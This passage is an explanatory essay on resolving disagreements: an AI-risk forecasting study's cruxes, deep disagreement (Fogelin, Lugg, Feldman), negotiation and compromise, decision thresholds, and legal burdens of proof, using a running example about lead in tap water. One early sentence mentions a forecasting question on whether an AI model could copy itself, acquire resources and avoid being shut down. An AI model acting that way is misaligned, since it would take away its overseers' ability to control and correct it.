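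The 11 sceptics were two experts on the subject and nine superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by members of the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read, argued online and on video calls, and proposed cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

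| | Median forecast before | Median forecast after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small movement had little to do with the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to the risk after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding does not explain the result either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

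To measure the cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely each event was and what they would believe if it did or did not happen. Ana and Ben made the same calculation for the test kit. In one of the report's illustrations, a person who puts the risk at 25 per cent thinks an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. Their forecast will fall to 6.2 per cent if the event happens and rise to 29.7 per cent if it doesn't. At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was about as informative for them as this one. But the answer to a question may change one person's forecast without changing the other's, or may even move the two forecasts further apart.

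The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if such a finding were made, and the concerned group would worry less if it were not. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

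The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives a reason to expect something like this. If a single question were likely to remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about AI safety research, while the sceptics' were mostly about deadly technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

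The study is discouraging for crux-finding on a hard question, but it is small. The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and there was no comparison group that talked without looking for cruxes. The 5 per cent figure depends on people's guesses about how they would react to events that had not happened. The forecasts date from the spring of 2023, before most of the progress in AI that the participants were trying to predict, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes the project in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Most of the questions will not have answers until 2030.

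The groups' estimates were much closer when they were asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The median sceptic thought there was a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant thought there was a 40 per cent chance. They disagreed mainly about how soon this might happen. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also disagreed about how far to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, which made it harder to find evidence that both would consider strong.

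## When argument cannot resolve the difference

People who look for evidence that both sides will accept can fail in two ways. They may agree on what would settle the question but be unable to get it, in which case the argument has stalled. Or they may not agree on what would settle it, which may mean they have a deep disagreement, one that extends to the basic commitments by which they judge evidence.

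### Telling a stalled argument from a deep one

Ana and Ben can usually find out which kind of difference they have by asking each other "why?" until they have no further answers. Suppose the test kit gives 11 micrograms per litre and then 9. Both results fall in the range where they had agreed to test again, and no laboratory can take samples until spring. Ben still doesn't accept the claim. Ana asks why, and he says that kits can be wrong by that much. She asks why he would trust a laboratory more, and he says that a laboratory checks its instruments against samples of known strength. Ana agrees with that, so they have reached something they both accept and lack only a laboratory result.

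Ben might instead say that he would reject the laboratory's figure too, because laboratories work to official standards and officials lie about water. He believes the water is all right because his family has drunk it for sixty years and they are all well. Ana replies that his family's health can't show how much lead there is in a glass. When she offers measurements from a university, he counts the university among the officials. Each now rejects the kind of evidence the other relies on, and neither can offer a reason that doesn't depend on evidence the other rejects.

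Ana and Ben's original dispute had only stalled, and Ana's refusal to show the report is not a sign that their disagreement is this deep. Ben asked for the report because he would count a sound one as evidence, and Ana mentioned it because she already does.

Adams, in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, gives the question of who killed President Kennedy as an example of a dispute that may never end but is not deep. People know what evidence would count, but too little of it survives. Adams also advises a hospital on ethical questions, and he applies the distinction to Terri Schiavo, an American woman who suffered severe brain damage at 26. Her husband wanted doctors to remove her feeding tube, and her parents fought to keep it. They disagreed about several things:

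- They disagreed about what she would have wanted. Both sides thought her own wishes should count, and they did not seem to differ about how people normally make such wishes known, but she had left no written instructions. Adams thinks this dispute was probably impossible to resolve but not deep.
- They disagreed about whether she had any awareness. Here they also lacked an agreed way of finding out, so the dispute looked deep. Adams adds that neuroscientists might later develop a test that everyone accepts.
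- They disagreed about whether it is ever permissible to remove a feeding tube. One side thought that doing so always means starving the patient, and the other that it can be an act of compassion. This is his best candidate for a deep disagreement.

Even the last dispute might not be deep. Both sides might accept that the patient's best interests should decide, and nobody can know beforehand that this shared belief won't help them resolve it. Adams concludes that the only way to discover that a disagreement is deep is to go on arguing as if it were not. He admits that few people have time to go through everything they have in common. But Ana and Ben can stop without proving that their disagreement is deep, if they judge that another evening of argument is unlikely to help.

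### Fogelin's argument

The idea of deep disagreement comes from Fogelin's essay *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985). He imagines someone planning a shopping trip who wants to pick up the fish last. His companion says the supermarket should come last, or the ice cream will melt. He mentions the traffic over there at that hour, and the companion points out that it is Saturday. They can argue like this because they both know the local roads and both want fresh fish and frozen ice cream, without having to say so. People who argue successfully also share ways of settling questions of fact. Two baseball fans who disagree about a player's record can look it up because both trust record books.

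Fogelin's argument can be set out in steps:

1. People can argue only if they share many beliefs and preferences, as well as procedures for resolving disagreements.
2. A deep disagreement comes from "a clash of framework propositions", the basic commitments within which each side gives its reasons.
3. People in a deep disagreement therefore lack the shared background that argument requires.
4. They can't repair this by arguing about the framework propositions directly, because each of these belongs to a whole system of beliefs and ways of acting that support one another.
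5. Argument therefore cannot resolve a deep disagreement.

One of Fogelin's examples is abortion. Two people can agree about when a fetus's heart starts beating, and even that human life is sacred, yet disagree about whether the fetus has the moral status of a person. Another example is racial quotas. He thinks opponents of quotas assume that only individuals have moral claims, whereas supporters assume that one social group can have a claim against another. The two sides could agree on all the history and statistics without narrowing their disagreement.

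Fogelin distinguishes deep disagreement from stubbornness. To call someone stubborn is to say that they are ignoring reasons they would accept if they had less at stake, which presupposes some common ground. He also does not claim that deep disagreements are common. Someone whose religious views seem mad to us may still give excellent advice about short-term leases.

Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, Fogelin says that when reasons run out, only persuasion remains, as when missionaries convert people. Adams takes him to recommend non-rational persuasion for deep disagreements, but Fogelin is more hesitant. He asks what would be wrong with using such techniques from the start, and answers that people in a normal argument claim to be appealing to common ground, so others can hold them to that claim.

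The third step is the weakest, because two people can differ about some basic commitments and still share most of the others. Fogelin himself says that argument becomes impossible only to the extent that the shared background is missing. He has therefore shown only that argument fails at certain points, which may not be the ones that matter.

### Lugg and Feldman's replies

In *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, Lugg (1986) argues, contrary to Fogelin, that people often reach common ground by arguing and don't need all of it beforehand. People have argued about abortion for years, some of them very well, which they could not have done if they had nothing in common. Even without neutral ground, each side can point out unnoticed strengths in its own view and weaknesses in the other's. If Ben distrusts laboratories because officials once covered up a case of contamination, Ana might be able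 to show him that a laboratory exposed it.

Lugg agreed that nobody at the time could satisfactorily resolve the dispute over quotas, but he thought it possible and perhaps likely that people would later be able to. Forty years on, Americans still disagree about quotas, so his example gives his optimism little support. He also suggested that the two sides might meanwhile negotiate a position they could both live with, which they could do even if they never resolved the dispute.

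Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that two people can resolve a disagreement by both suspending judgment, an option he says Fogelin overlooked. Suppose they disagree about who won baseball's World Series in 1955, and each finds support in an equally reliable encyclopedia. Having read his own source first, or having bet on the answer, gives neither person a good reason to favour it. Both should suspend judgment until they learn more. This resolves their disagreement, because neither still believes what the other denies, but it does not resolve the question of who won.

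Feldman thinks the same outcome is possible for framework propositions. The evidence supports the proposition, counts against it, or is neutral, and if it is neutral, both sides should suspend judgment. Drawing on his argument about evidence of evidence, he also thinks that if one side has evidence it can't share, reporting that it has such evidence carries much the same force as sharing it.

This is too optimistic about Ana's report. The two baseball fans can read both encyclopedias, but of the two neighbours only Ana has read the report, so suspending judgment suits Ben much better than her. If he had been insisting that the water was fine, suspending judgment would be real progress, because they could then concentrate on her claim.

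Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, objects that Feldman has settled for mere consensus. Two people who both end up without an opinion agree in a sense, but they have not found the substantial common ground that Fogelin was concerned with. She also points out that epistemologists tend to think the problem Fogelin raised is that framework propositions are beyond the reach of reason, while argumentation theorists tend to think it is the lack of common ground. Feldman answers the epistemologists' version, but Lugg's reply is more relevant to the other one because he tries to explain where common ground could come from.

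Suspending judgment is also much easier for a short time. *Persistent disagreement* says that two equally good spellers who disagree about how to spell "ignominious" should probably both suspend judgment and look in a dictionary, but that the serious difficulty comes when there is no obvious way to resolve the matter. Ben could easily have no opinion about the water until the post arrives. But if he has a baby and no laboratory result until spring, he has to fill the bottle with something tonight, whatever he believes.

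Scholars still disagree about what makes a disagreement deep. *What are Deep Disagreements?* (2025) tries to make sense of their many seemingly different descriptions. The choice of description matters because a disagreement might be possible to resolve under one and impossible under another. The equal weight view implies that peers can rationally resolve even deep disagreements, and *Deep Disagreements and Rational Resolution* (2021) examines a challenge from people who find this implication untenable. The view may also be hard to apply at all, since Ana could hardly tell that Ben was right as often as she was if they had no agreed way to check. Wang draws on Hegel to question an assumption that optimists and pessimists often share, that argument is the only rational way to resolve a deep disagreement.

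### From persuading to negotiating

If Ana and Ben can't agree about the water, they may still agree about filters. In 1995 Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished several types of dialogue by how they start and what they are for. In a persuasion dialogue, people who disagree try to convince each other with reasons the other is willing to accept. In a negotiation dialogue, people with conflicting interests or opinions each try to get as much as possible while cooperating to reach a deal.

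An offer can't replace a reason. In an example from Walton, a customer tells a car salesman that he won't buy a car because he isn't convinced it has adequate safety features, such as anti-lock brakes. The salesman responds by offering $1,000 off the price. The customer may be pleased, but he has learned nothing about the brakes. Walton and Krabbe call this the fallacy of bargaining if someone replaces arguments with offers without the other person's agreement. Ana would commit it if Ben asked how she knew about the lead and she offered to pay for his filter instead of answering.

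People can avoid the fallacy by changing openly from one kind of dialogue to the other. Van Laar and Krabbe (2016), in *Reply to David Godden's Commentary on "Splitting a Difference of Opinion"*, defend this change for people who have a practical decision to make. Their account of when it is reasonable comes down to these conditions:

- The two have to decide what to do as well as what to believe.
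- They have seriously tried to convince each other, and more argument seems unlikely to resolve the difference.
- Whoever wants to negotiate makes this clear, so that the other can refuse.
- Each would prefer some available deal to a lasting dispute.
- Both accept the deal freely. One may threaten to leave the negotiation, but may not intimidate the other.

Suppose that Ana wants the tenants' shared fund to pay for filters in all 20 flats, and Ben wants it to pay for none. Each of them could finish the argument in one of three positions, which makes nine possible outcomes:

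| | Ben keeps his proposal | Ben accepts Ana's proposal | Ben drops his proposal but still doubts hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps her proposal | Stalemate | Resolved in Ana's favour | Only Ana has a proposal left |
| Ana accepts Ben's proposal | Resolved in Ben's favour | They have changed places | Ana supports Ben's old proposal, which he has dropped |
| Ana drops her proposal but still doubts his | Only Ben has a proposal left | Ben supports Ana's old proposal, which she has dropped | Neither has a proposal left |

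Van Laar and Krabbe think that a stalemate leads most naturally to negotiation, because both people still have something to bargain with. If either person has changed their mind but the two have not reached agreement, they would usually do better to look for new options together. The same is true if both have dropped their proposals, even though this resolves their original difference.

Ana can give Ben several reasons to negotiate, though he doesn't have to accept any of them. The simplest is that arguing has achieved nothing and a deal might achieve something. She can also say that neither can be sure they have thought of everything, so a plan that includes something from each may be safer. Ben could reply that this is a reason to look for a better plan, not to trade. She could say that neighbours get on better when each gives way a little, and he could answer that some principles should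 not be compromised.

### Filters for flats with small children

Small children live in six of the 20 flats. A filter costs £50 a year, so Ana's plan would cost £1,000, or £50 per flat. Suppose she and Ben agree that the fund will buy filters only for those six flats. That would cost £300, or £15 per flat.

There is a reason to treat these flats differently from the others. Ben thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the water is over the limit, so for him the average price of each needed filter is £50 ÷ 0.2 = £250. Ana thinks the chance is 90 per cent, so for her it is £50 ÷ 0.9, or about £56. Lead is most harmful to small children, so Ben might think £250 a reasonable price for protecting a toddler but not for protecting himself, while Ana thinks £56 reasonable for anyone. Fitting six filters in randomly chosen flats would cost the same but please both of them less.

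A compromise has to be worse for each side than its original proposal. If Ben decided that the fund ought to buy the six filters anyway, he would not be compromising, because he would have given up nothing. But he would rather the parents bought their own filters, and he agrees to pay £15 a year towards something he thinks is probably unnecessary. Ana accepts that 14 flats, including her own, will have no filter.

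Each of them is now committed to paying and to letting the fitter in. They are also committed to the view that this plan is worth carrying out given their disagreement about the water. If another tenant objects, the two of them should be able to explain why the plan is better than doing nothing, and why they know of no better one that both would accept.

They have not agreed that there is a bit of lead in the water, or that it is safe for adults. Van Laar and Krabbe use the term "fallacy of middle ground" for the mistake of treating a compromise as a resolution. They imagine two prisoners, each of whom thinks he deserves a reward of 5 and the other deserves nothing. The prisoners agree to take 3 each. A prisoner can accept this and still think he deserves 5, but he commits the fallacy if he concludes from the agreement that he deserves only 3. People can also make the opposite mistake of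 refusing every compromise because they think it would betray their beliefs. Ben can pay his £15 and still tell people he doubts there is too much lead.

### Whether the deal rewards the wrong behaviour

The philosopher David Godden objected that people can't bargain over which of two claims is better supported. In his example, a divorcing couple each say that the other is unfit to bring up their children, and a mediator persuades them to share custody. Godden argued that any rational outsider ought to reject this agreement, because shared custody is acceptable only if both parents are fit, and the couple have not resolved whether they are.

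Van Laar and Krabbe accept that their account does not simply carry over to questions with no practical side. But they point out that many practical disputes depend on factual ones. Two groups might both want to limit global warming to two degrees and disagree only about whether a set of measures is enough. They could reasonably adopt some of the extra measures that one group wants. If they had a judge whom both considered rational and neutral, they should follow that judge's view, but most people in a dispute have no such judge.

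Godden also asked why reasons good enough to support a compromise could not have resolved the original argument. Van Laar and Krabbe answer that these reasons are of a different kind. People accept a compromise partly because they can't persuade the other side and a lasting dispute would be harmful. Neither fact shows that the compromise is the best plan on its merits.

This reply works better for the filters than for the divorce. The filters do some good if Ana is right and little harm if Ben is. But if one parent is dangerous, shared custody puts the children in danger for half of every week. Adams has a similar worry about hospitals. Suppose a doctor wants to give a patient a breathing tube and a feeding tube, and the family refuses both. They could compromise on the breathing tube alone, but they would be serving their own need for peace when they should be asking what is best for the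 patient. Ana and Ben should likewise judge their deal by what it does for the children, and ask the parents before they agree to it. A tenant who is expecting a baby might object to leaving 14 flats without filters.

Godden has since taken the objection further with John Casey. They argue that if people may turn to negotiation whenever argument fails, they have an incentive to exaggerate their demands and to give up on the argument too early. Suppose Ana sincerely thinks 12 flats need filters and expects Ben to meet her halfway. If she asks for 12, she will get six, but if she asks for 20, she will get ten. Ben has an incentive to ignore her arguments, because she will then have to make him an offer sooner.

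Requiring both sides to have argued seriously does not remove this danger, because it is hard to tell whether someone has. The neighbours can reduce it by justifying each filter with a reason both accept, such as that a small child lives in the flat, instead of splitting the difference between two numbers. Ana then gains nothing by starting at 20.

Godden and Casey also say that a preference that rests on no reasons, such as liking strawberry ice cream, can be traded but isn't worth arguing about. When someone has reasons for a preference, it can be argued about, but they think trading it is a mistake, because a payment doesn't make the reasons any better or worse. They are right that Ana can't improve her evidence by making Ben an offer. But Ben has traded only £15 and his opposition to the plan. The objection would apply if he changed his opinion of the water because of the deal.

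### When the person who withheld the evidence gains

Van Laar and Krabbe concede that plea bargaining, in which a defendant makes a deal with the prosecutor, is very risky, partly because the prosecutor may profit from being better informed. Ana has a similar advantage over Ben, because she knows what is in the report. Ending the dispute does not make their deal fair. Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, treats it as an open philosophical problem how to assess agreements that end a conflict but are lopsided or require people to compromise their principles.

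Suppose that Ana could get all 20 filters by showing Ben a strong report, and none by showing him a weak one:

| | She shows the report | She refuses and there is no deal | She refuses and they make the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report is strong | 20 filters | 0 filters | 6 filters |
| The report is weak | 0 filters | 0 filters | 6 filters |

If Ana's report is weak, the compromise gives her six filters that she could not have got by showing the report. If it is strong, she gets 14 fewer filters by refusing to show it, so she would refuse only for some other reason, such as a promise. Unless Ben knows of such a reason, he should be more suspicious of a refusal if Ana expected him to offer a compromise anyway. The other tenants may also notice that she got something by making a claim and refusing to support it.

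Ben can deal with this by making the terms depend on the evidence. For example, Ana could pay the £300 herself now, and the fund could repay her if the laboratory finds more than 10 micrograms per litre in the spring. Her expected cost is £30 if she is 90 per cent sure that it will, but £240 if she privately thinks the chance is 20 per cent. The arrangement is much like a bet, so she may have innocent reasons to refuse it. If she can't spare £300, the fund could pay first and she could repay it in instalments if the result is clean.

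If Ana kept the report private because of a promise, she did nothing wrong by benefiting from the deal, as long as Ben knew he was agreeing without having seen the report. If she invented the report, he made the deal partly because of a lie, and he can fairly ask to reopen the deal and get his money back.

### How to stop

Walton and Krabbe complained that people often start bargaining without properly closing the argument. To close it, Ana or Ben only has to say, "I don't think we're going to agree about this, so let's leave it," and the other has to accept that. Neither should add a last argument on the way out, because the other will want to answer it. They should also write down where they stopped, while they still remember it the same way:

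| What to record | What Ana and Ben might write |
|---|---|
| What Ana claims | Water left overnight in the pipes to the kitchen taps contains more than 10 micrograms of lead per litre. The fund should pay for filters in every flat |
| What Ben claims | The fund should not pay for filters. He doubts Ana's claim about the water but does not claim that the water is safe |
| What he asked for | The laboratory report, or the name of the laboratory and the date of the test |
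| What she answered | She refused both, because she had promised to keep the report private |
| What they tried | Two kit tests, with results of 11 and 9 |
| What they will do | The fund will buy filters for the six flats with small children. Neither will cite this as evidence about the water |
| What would reopen the question about the water | A laboratory result, or permission for Ana to show the report |
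| What would reopen the deal | A new baby in the building, or a change in the price of filters |

They should describe the refusal in words that both would sign. Ana can sign a statement that she refused to show the report, but not one that she has no report. Ben then can't claim later that she admitted having no evidence, and she can't claim that she showed him the report. The record should also include her reason for refusing.

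Ana has not met her burden of proof by agreeing to stop. If she brings up the lead again in February, Ben can ask for the report again. If nothing on the list has changed, he can also decline to repeat the argument. When the laboratory result arrives, neither of them can refuse to look at it.

If their disagreement turned out to be deep, they should also write down the commitments where their "why?" questions ended. If Ben can't think of anything that would reopen the question about the water, he should write that down too, so that Ana knows not to spend another evening on it.

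## Deciding while the question is open

Ana and Ben can leave the question about the water open for months, but if Ben has a baby, he still has to decide which water to put in the bottle. Tap water carries the same risk for the baby whether Ben believes it is safe or has no opinion.

### How sure Ben has to be

A filter for Ben's flat costs £50 a year, or £300 to protect the child for six years. Suppose the filter removes all the lead, and Ben puts the harm from six years of unfiltered water at £3,000 if the water is over the limit. Few parents would like to name such a figure, but even if Ben refuses to, he still has to choose whether to buy the filter, and his choice will imply a rough figure.

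He could make either of two mistakes. If he buys the filter and the water is fine, he wastes £300. If he goes without it and the water is over the limit, he suffers £3,000 of harm but saves the price of the filter, so he is £2,700 worse off than if he had bought it. Let *p* be his credence that the water is over the limit. On average, buying the filter needlessly costs him (1 − *p*) × £300, and wrongly going without it costs him *p* × £2,700. These are equal when:

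*p* = 300 ÷ (300 + 2,700) = 10%

He should therefore buy the filter if his credence is above 10 per cent. The same formula works for any choice between acting and not acting. The threshold is the loss from acting needlessly, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly failing to act. For the man with the gutters, the formula gives the 99 per cent he needed before climbing his brother's ladder.

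Ben's credence in Ana's claim was about 18 per cent after she refused to show him the report. At that level, doing nothing would cost him £545 on average, so he should pay £300 for the filter even though he thinks she is probably wrong. Buying it does not commit him to her claim, just as buying fire insurance does not commit anyone to the view that their house will burn down. He doesn't need an exact figure. His credence might have been different depending on why she refused, but buying the filter would have been the better choice at every possible value except the lowest, 9 per cent.

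A neighbour without children might put the harm at £500, which would raise the threshold to 60 per cent. She and Ben could agree on how likely the water is to be over the limit and still disagree about whether to buy filters. If they didn't notice this, they could end up arguing about how much lead is in the water when they differ only in how much they stand to lose.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a laboratory offers to test Ben's tap for £40 and its results are always right. He would pay the £40 whatever the result, and then buy the filter only if he needed it. The home kit from the earlier test is less reliable. It misses one unsafe sample in ten and gives a false alarm for one safe sample in twenty. If it also costs £40, his options compare like this:

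| What Ben does | Average cost at a credence of 18% |
|---|---|
| Nothing | £545 |
| Buys the filter at once | £300 |
| Uses the kit, and buys the filter if the result is bad | £40 for the kit + £61 for filters + £55 for harm the kit misses = £156 |
| Pays for the accurate test, and buys the filter if he needs it | £40 for the test + £55 for filters = £95 |

The accurate test saves him £205 compared with buying the filter at once. If the result takes weeks, he still saves money as long as he spends less than that on bottled water while he waits.

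Ana would choose differently at the same prices. She is 90 per cent sure that the water is over the limit, and a clean result from the kit would lower that only to 49 per cent. That is still far above 10 per cent, so if she had a baby too, she would buy the filter whatever the kit showed and would have no reason to buy the kit. Even the accurate test would not be worth buying, because she would pay £40 and then probably need the filter as well, for an average of £310.

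At these prices, the accurate test is worth buying for anyone whose credence is between about 1.5 and 87 per cent. So if Ana declines to share the cost, she may simply be too sure of the answer to need the test. But these figures leave out the benefit of bringing her and Ben closer to agreement, which a test can also do. If she wants his vote for new pipes, changing his mind may be worth £40 to her.

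### How the law ends a standoff

Ben can choose his own threshold when only his household is affected. When two people want incompatible things from each other, someone has to set a threshold for both of them and decide what happens if the evidence doesn't meet it. Wigmore's investor, M, already has a default. If he remains in doubt about A's property, he keeps his money, and B gets what he wanted without proving anything.

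M's threshold, like Ben's, depends on what he stands to gain or lose. Suppose he would gain £500 if the investment went well and lose £1,000 if it went badly. He should invest only if he thinks the chance of success is above two-thirds. A could convince him that success is more likely than not without giving him enough reason to invest. *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* describes the exchange as a deliberation that turns into an attempt at persuasion. M wants to know what to do, but that depends on a question of fact, so A and B argue about the fact.

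A judge who can't make up her mind must still either order the defendant to pay or leave the plaintiff with nothing. The law therefore fixes in advance who loses when she is undecided. Prakken and Sartor's *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* explains how the burdens of production and persuasion determine the loser at different times.

The burden of production applies before anyone weighs the evidence. The party who bears it must bring enough evidence to make a point worth deciding. The standard is low: some courts ask for a "scintilla", and others for enough that reasonable people could disagree. If the party brings nothing, the judge rules against that party on the point without leaving it to a jury. The burden of persuasion applies once all the evidence is in. If the judge or jury is still in doubt, the party who bears that burden loses.

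Suppose a man says that a woman accepted his offer, and sues her for breaking the contract. To win, he must bring some evidence that she accepted and persuade the court that it is more probable than not that she did. She replies that she was insane at the time. Insanity is an exception to the rule that acceptance makes a contract, so she must bring evidence of her insanity and persuade the court of it to the same standard. If the evidence about her sanity is evenly balanced, the contract stands.

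In criminal cases the two burdens can fall on different sides. A person on trial for murder who pleads self-defence has to bring some evidence of it, because prosecutors can't be expected to disprove every possible excuse. Once she has, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she did not act in self-defence, or the jury must acquit her.

Prakken and Sartor distinguish both of these from what lawyers call a tactical burden. If two witnesses testify that the woman accepted the offer, the law still doesn't require her to prove that she didn't. But she will probably lose if she says nothing, so she would be wise to show that the witnesses are unreliable. A tactical burden falls on whoever would lose if the trial stopped at that moment, so it can pass back and forth many times, like a local burden in an ordinary argument.

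Ordinary civil cases usually require a claim to be more probable than not. Some require "clear and convincing" evidence, and criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Ben's formula roughly explains these standards. If wrongly ordering a defendant to pay is as bad as wrongly refusing to, the threshold is 50 per cent. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent.

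Prakken and Sartor point out that a party can fail to meet the burden of persuasion without the judge being convinced that the claim is false. If a court thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that the woman accepted the offer, it will rule for her, and she will owe nothing. But she can't reasonably say afterwards that the court found she never accepted.

### How a burden turns "undecided" into a verdict

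Calegari and Sartor (2020) set out this step formally in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*. In one of their examples, a patient sues his doctor. The law makes her liable for the harm he suffered unless she was not negligent, and a doctor who followed the medical guidelines counts as not negligent. The two sides give conflicting evidence about whether she followed them, and neither side's evidence is stronger.

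Their method has two stages. It starts by ignoring burdens and labelling every argument according to these rules:

- Accept an argument if every argument that attacks it has been rejected.
- Reject an argument if at least one argument that attacks it has been accepted.
- Otherwise, leave it undecided.

The claim that the doctor followed the guidelines and the claim that she broke them contradict each other. Neither can be accepted until the other is rejected, so both remain undecided, and so does everything that depends on them. Nobody disputes that the patient suffered harm, but that is the only argument anyone can accept, so the judge has no answer yet.

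The next stage applies the burden of persuasion to whatever is still undecided. An argument for a conclusion that carries the burden must clearly win, so if it is still in doubt, it fails. The opposing argument then succeeds, even though it was equally doubtful. Under Italian law the doctor has to prove that she was not negligent. The last column of this table applies the same rules to a patient who has to prove that she was:

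| Argument | No burden applied | Doctor must disprove negligence | Patient must prove negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She followed the guidelines | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| She broke the guidelines | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| She was not negligent | Undecided | Rejected | Accepted |
| She was negligent | Undecided | Accepted | Rejected |
| The patient suffered harm | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
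| She is liable | Undecided | Accepted | Rejected |

The evidence is the same in all three columns. Whether the doctor pays depends only on who had to prove what, and nobody learns anything more about whether she followed the guidelines.

Calegari and Sartor also describe a way of completing the labels, so that whoever accepts that the doctor was negligent must also accept that she broke the guidelines. This makes the judgment tidier, but the court would be stating as fact something that the same evidence had left it unable to decide. If a medical board later asked whether she had broken the guidelines, the court could truthfully say only that it couldn't tell.

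Burdens can also be nested. The patient may have the burden of persuasion on whether the doctor is liable, while the doctor has it on whether she was negligent. The two burdens don't cancel out, because the method settles the earlier steps of an argument before the later ones. If the doctor fails to show that she was careful, she can't use her care to attack the patient's claim that she is liable, and the patient wins.

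The tenants could use the same method. Suppose the kit gives results of 11 and 9, on either side of the limit, and they have to vote before spring. If their rule is that the fund pays only when someone shows that the water is over the limit, it pays nothing. If the fund must be used to protect small children unless someone shows that the water is safe, it pays for the filters. It would be better to choose the rule before they see the results, when nobody knows whom it will favour.

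### Where to put the burden

Legal traditions usually place the burden of proof on whoever brings the claim. In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Hay and Spier (1997) argue that courts can use this burden to save money. They use the term to mean the burden of production. In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows and can afford to present it, and the court sees either all of it or none.

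Suppose the plaintiff has the burden of showing that the defendant was careless. If the evidence supports her, she presents it. If it doesn't, she has no reason to. The defendant never presents anything, because he will win without it if it favours him and lose by it if it doesn't. The court therefore pays for evidence only when the defendant was careless. If the defendant has the burden, everything is reversed, and the court pays for evidence only when he was careful. It reaches the right verdict in either case, so the only difference is the average cost:

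- Burden on the plaintiff: the chance that the defendant was careless × the plaintiff's cost of proving it
- Burden on the defendant: the chance that he was careful × his cost of proving it

Hay and Spier suppose that people take proper care 90 per cent of the time and that plaintiffs have to spend 50 per cent more than defendants to prove their case. For each £1 that a defendant would spend, putting the burden on the plaintiff costs 0.1 × £1.50 = 15p on average, and putting it on the defendant costs 0.9 × £1 = 90p. The plaintiff should therefore have the burden unless the court already knows something that is more than six times as likely after carelessness as after proper care. A failed operation would not usually be enough to shift the burden, since operations also fail when surgeons are careful. A surgical instrument left inside the patient might well be enough, and courts often make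 the surgeon explain it.

The rule also explains why someone who says he has repaid a debt has to show it. He can produce a receipt more easily than the lender can prove that no payment ever came. But if courts give defendants the burden too readily, people could bring worthless claims and demand a payment slightly smaller than the cost of disproving them.

Suppose a tenants' committee thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the water is over the limit. Ana could copy the report for £1, so making her prove the claim would cost 20p on average. Ben would have to pay £40 for a laboratory test whatever the result, because unlike Hay and Spier's defendant he doesn't know beforehand what the evidence will show. Ana should therefore have the burden of proof. But if she would have to break a promise to show the report, and would pay £300 to avoid that, making her prove the claim would cost £60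 on average, and it would be cheaper for Ben to test the tap.

The economist Hyun Song Shin reached a related conclusion. He argued that the better-informed side should bear more of the burden of proof, because its silence is stronger evidence. Suppose the landlord keeps the building's test records. If the water is safe, he has a 90 per cent chance of being able to prove it, and if it is unsafe, the tenants have only a 30 per cent chance of being able to prove that. Suppose also that each side shows whatever evidence helps it, and the arbiter receives nothing from either.

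The chance of this double silence is 70 per cent if the water is over the limit and 10 per cent if it is safe, which gives a likelihood ratio of 7. An arbiter who started at 50 per cent should now be 87.5 per cent confident that the water is over the limit. She should rule against the landlord, even though the tenants have shown her no evidence. This assumes that the landlord has no innocent reason to withhold a good result. A promise like Ana's would be such a reason, but landlords rarely have to promise to keep a clean water test secret.

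Sometimes the person who would normally have the burden of proof can't meet it. Lawyers call a demand for such impossible proof a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof. For example, a company with a patent on a way of making a product may see a rival selling the same product, but be unable to prove which process the rival used because it can't see inside the rival's factory. A court can reverse the burden and presume that the rival used the patented process unless the rival shows that it used another. Or it can leave the burden on the patent holder and order the rival to hand over its records.

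Reversing the burden helps here because the rival knows how it makes its own product. It helps much less if neither side can prove anything. If the man who accused his fiancée of cheating could find no evidence, moving the burden to her would only give her an equally impossible task.

### How high to set the standard

Who must bring evidence is a separate question from how strong it has to be. Hay and Spier illustrate this with an undisputed recording, such as a video of an accident, that either side could show. If both sides expect the court to rule for the plaintiff without the video, and neither shows it, the court can conclude that the video hurts the defendant. The court can draw this conclusion whether the standard of proof is 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

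The legal scholar Louis Kaplow complained in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that lawyers have given surprisingly little thought to how strict the standard should be. He suspects that civil courts use 50 per cent largely because it stands out among the possible numbers. He also thinks it is incomplete to defend the high criminal standard, as people usually do, by saying that the stakes are high, because acquitting a murderer is a high-stakes mistake too. In Ben's formula, doubling the harm from both mistakes doesn't change the threshold.

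Kaplow compares courts with doctors. It would be absurd for a surgeon to operate whenever a disease was more than 50 per cent likely, because some operations are worth having when the chance of disease is 5 per cent and others are not worth having when it is 80 per cent. It would be just as absurd to follow the rule that it is better to leave ten sick patients untreated than to operate on one healthy patient. A sensible doctor weighs the treatment's benefit to the sick against its harm to the healthy, as Ben did with the filter. Kaplow thinks officials should reason similarly about future conduct, for example when they decide whether to approve a drug.

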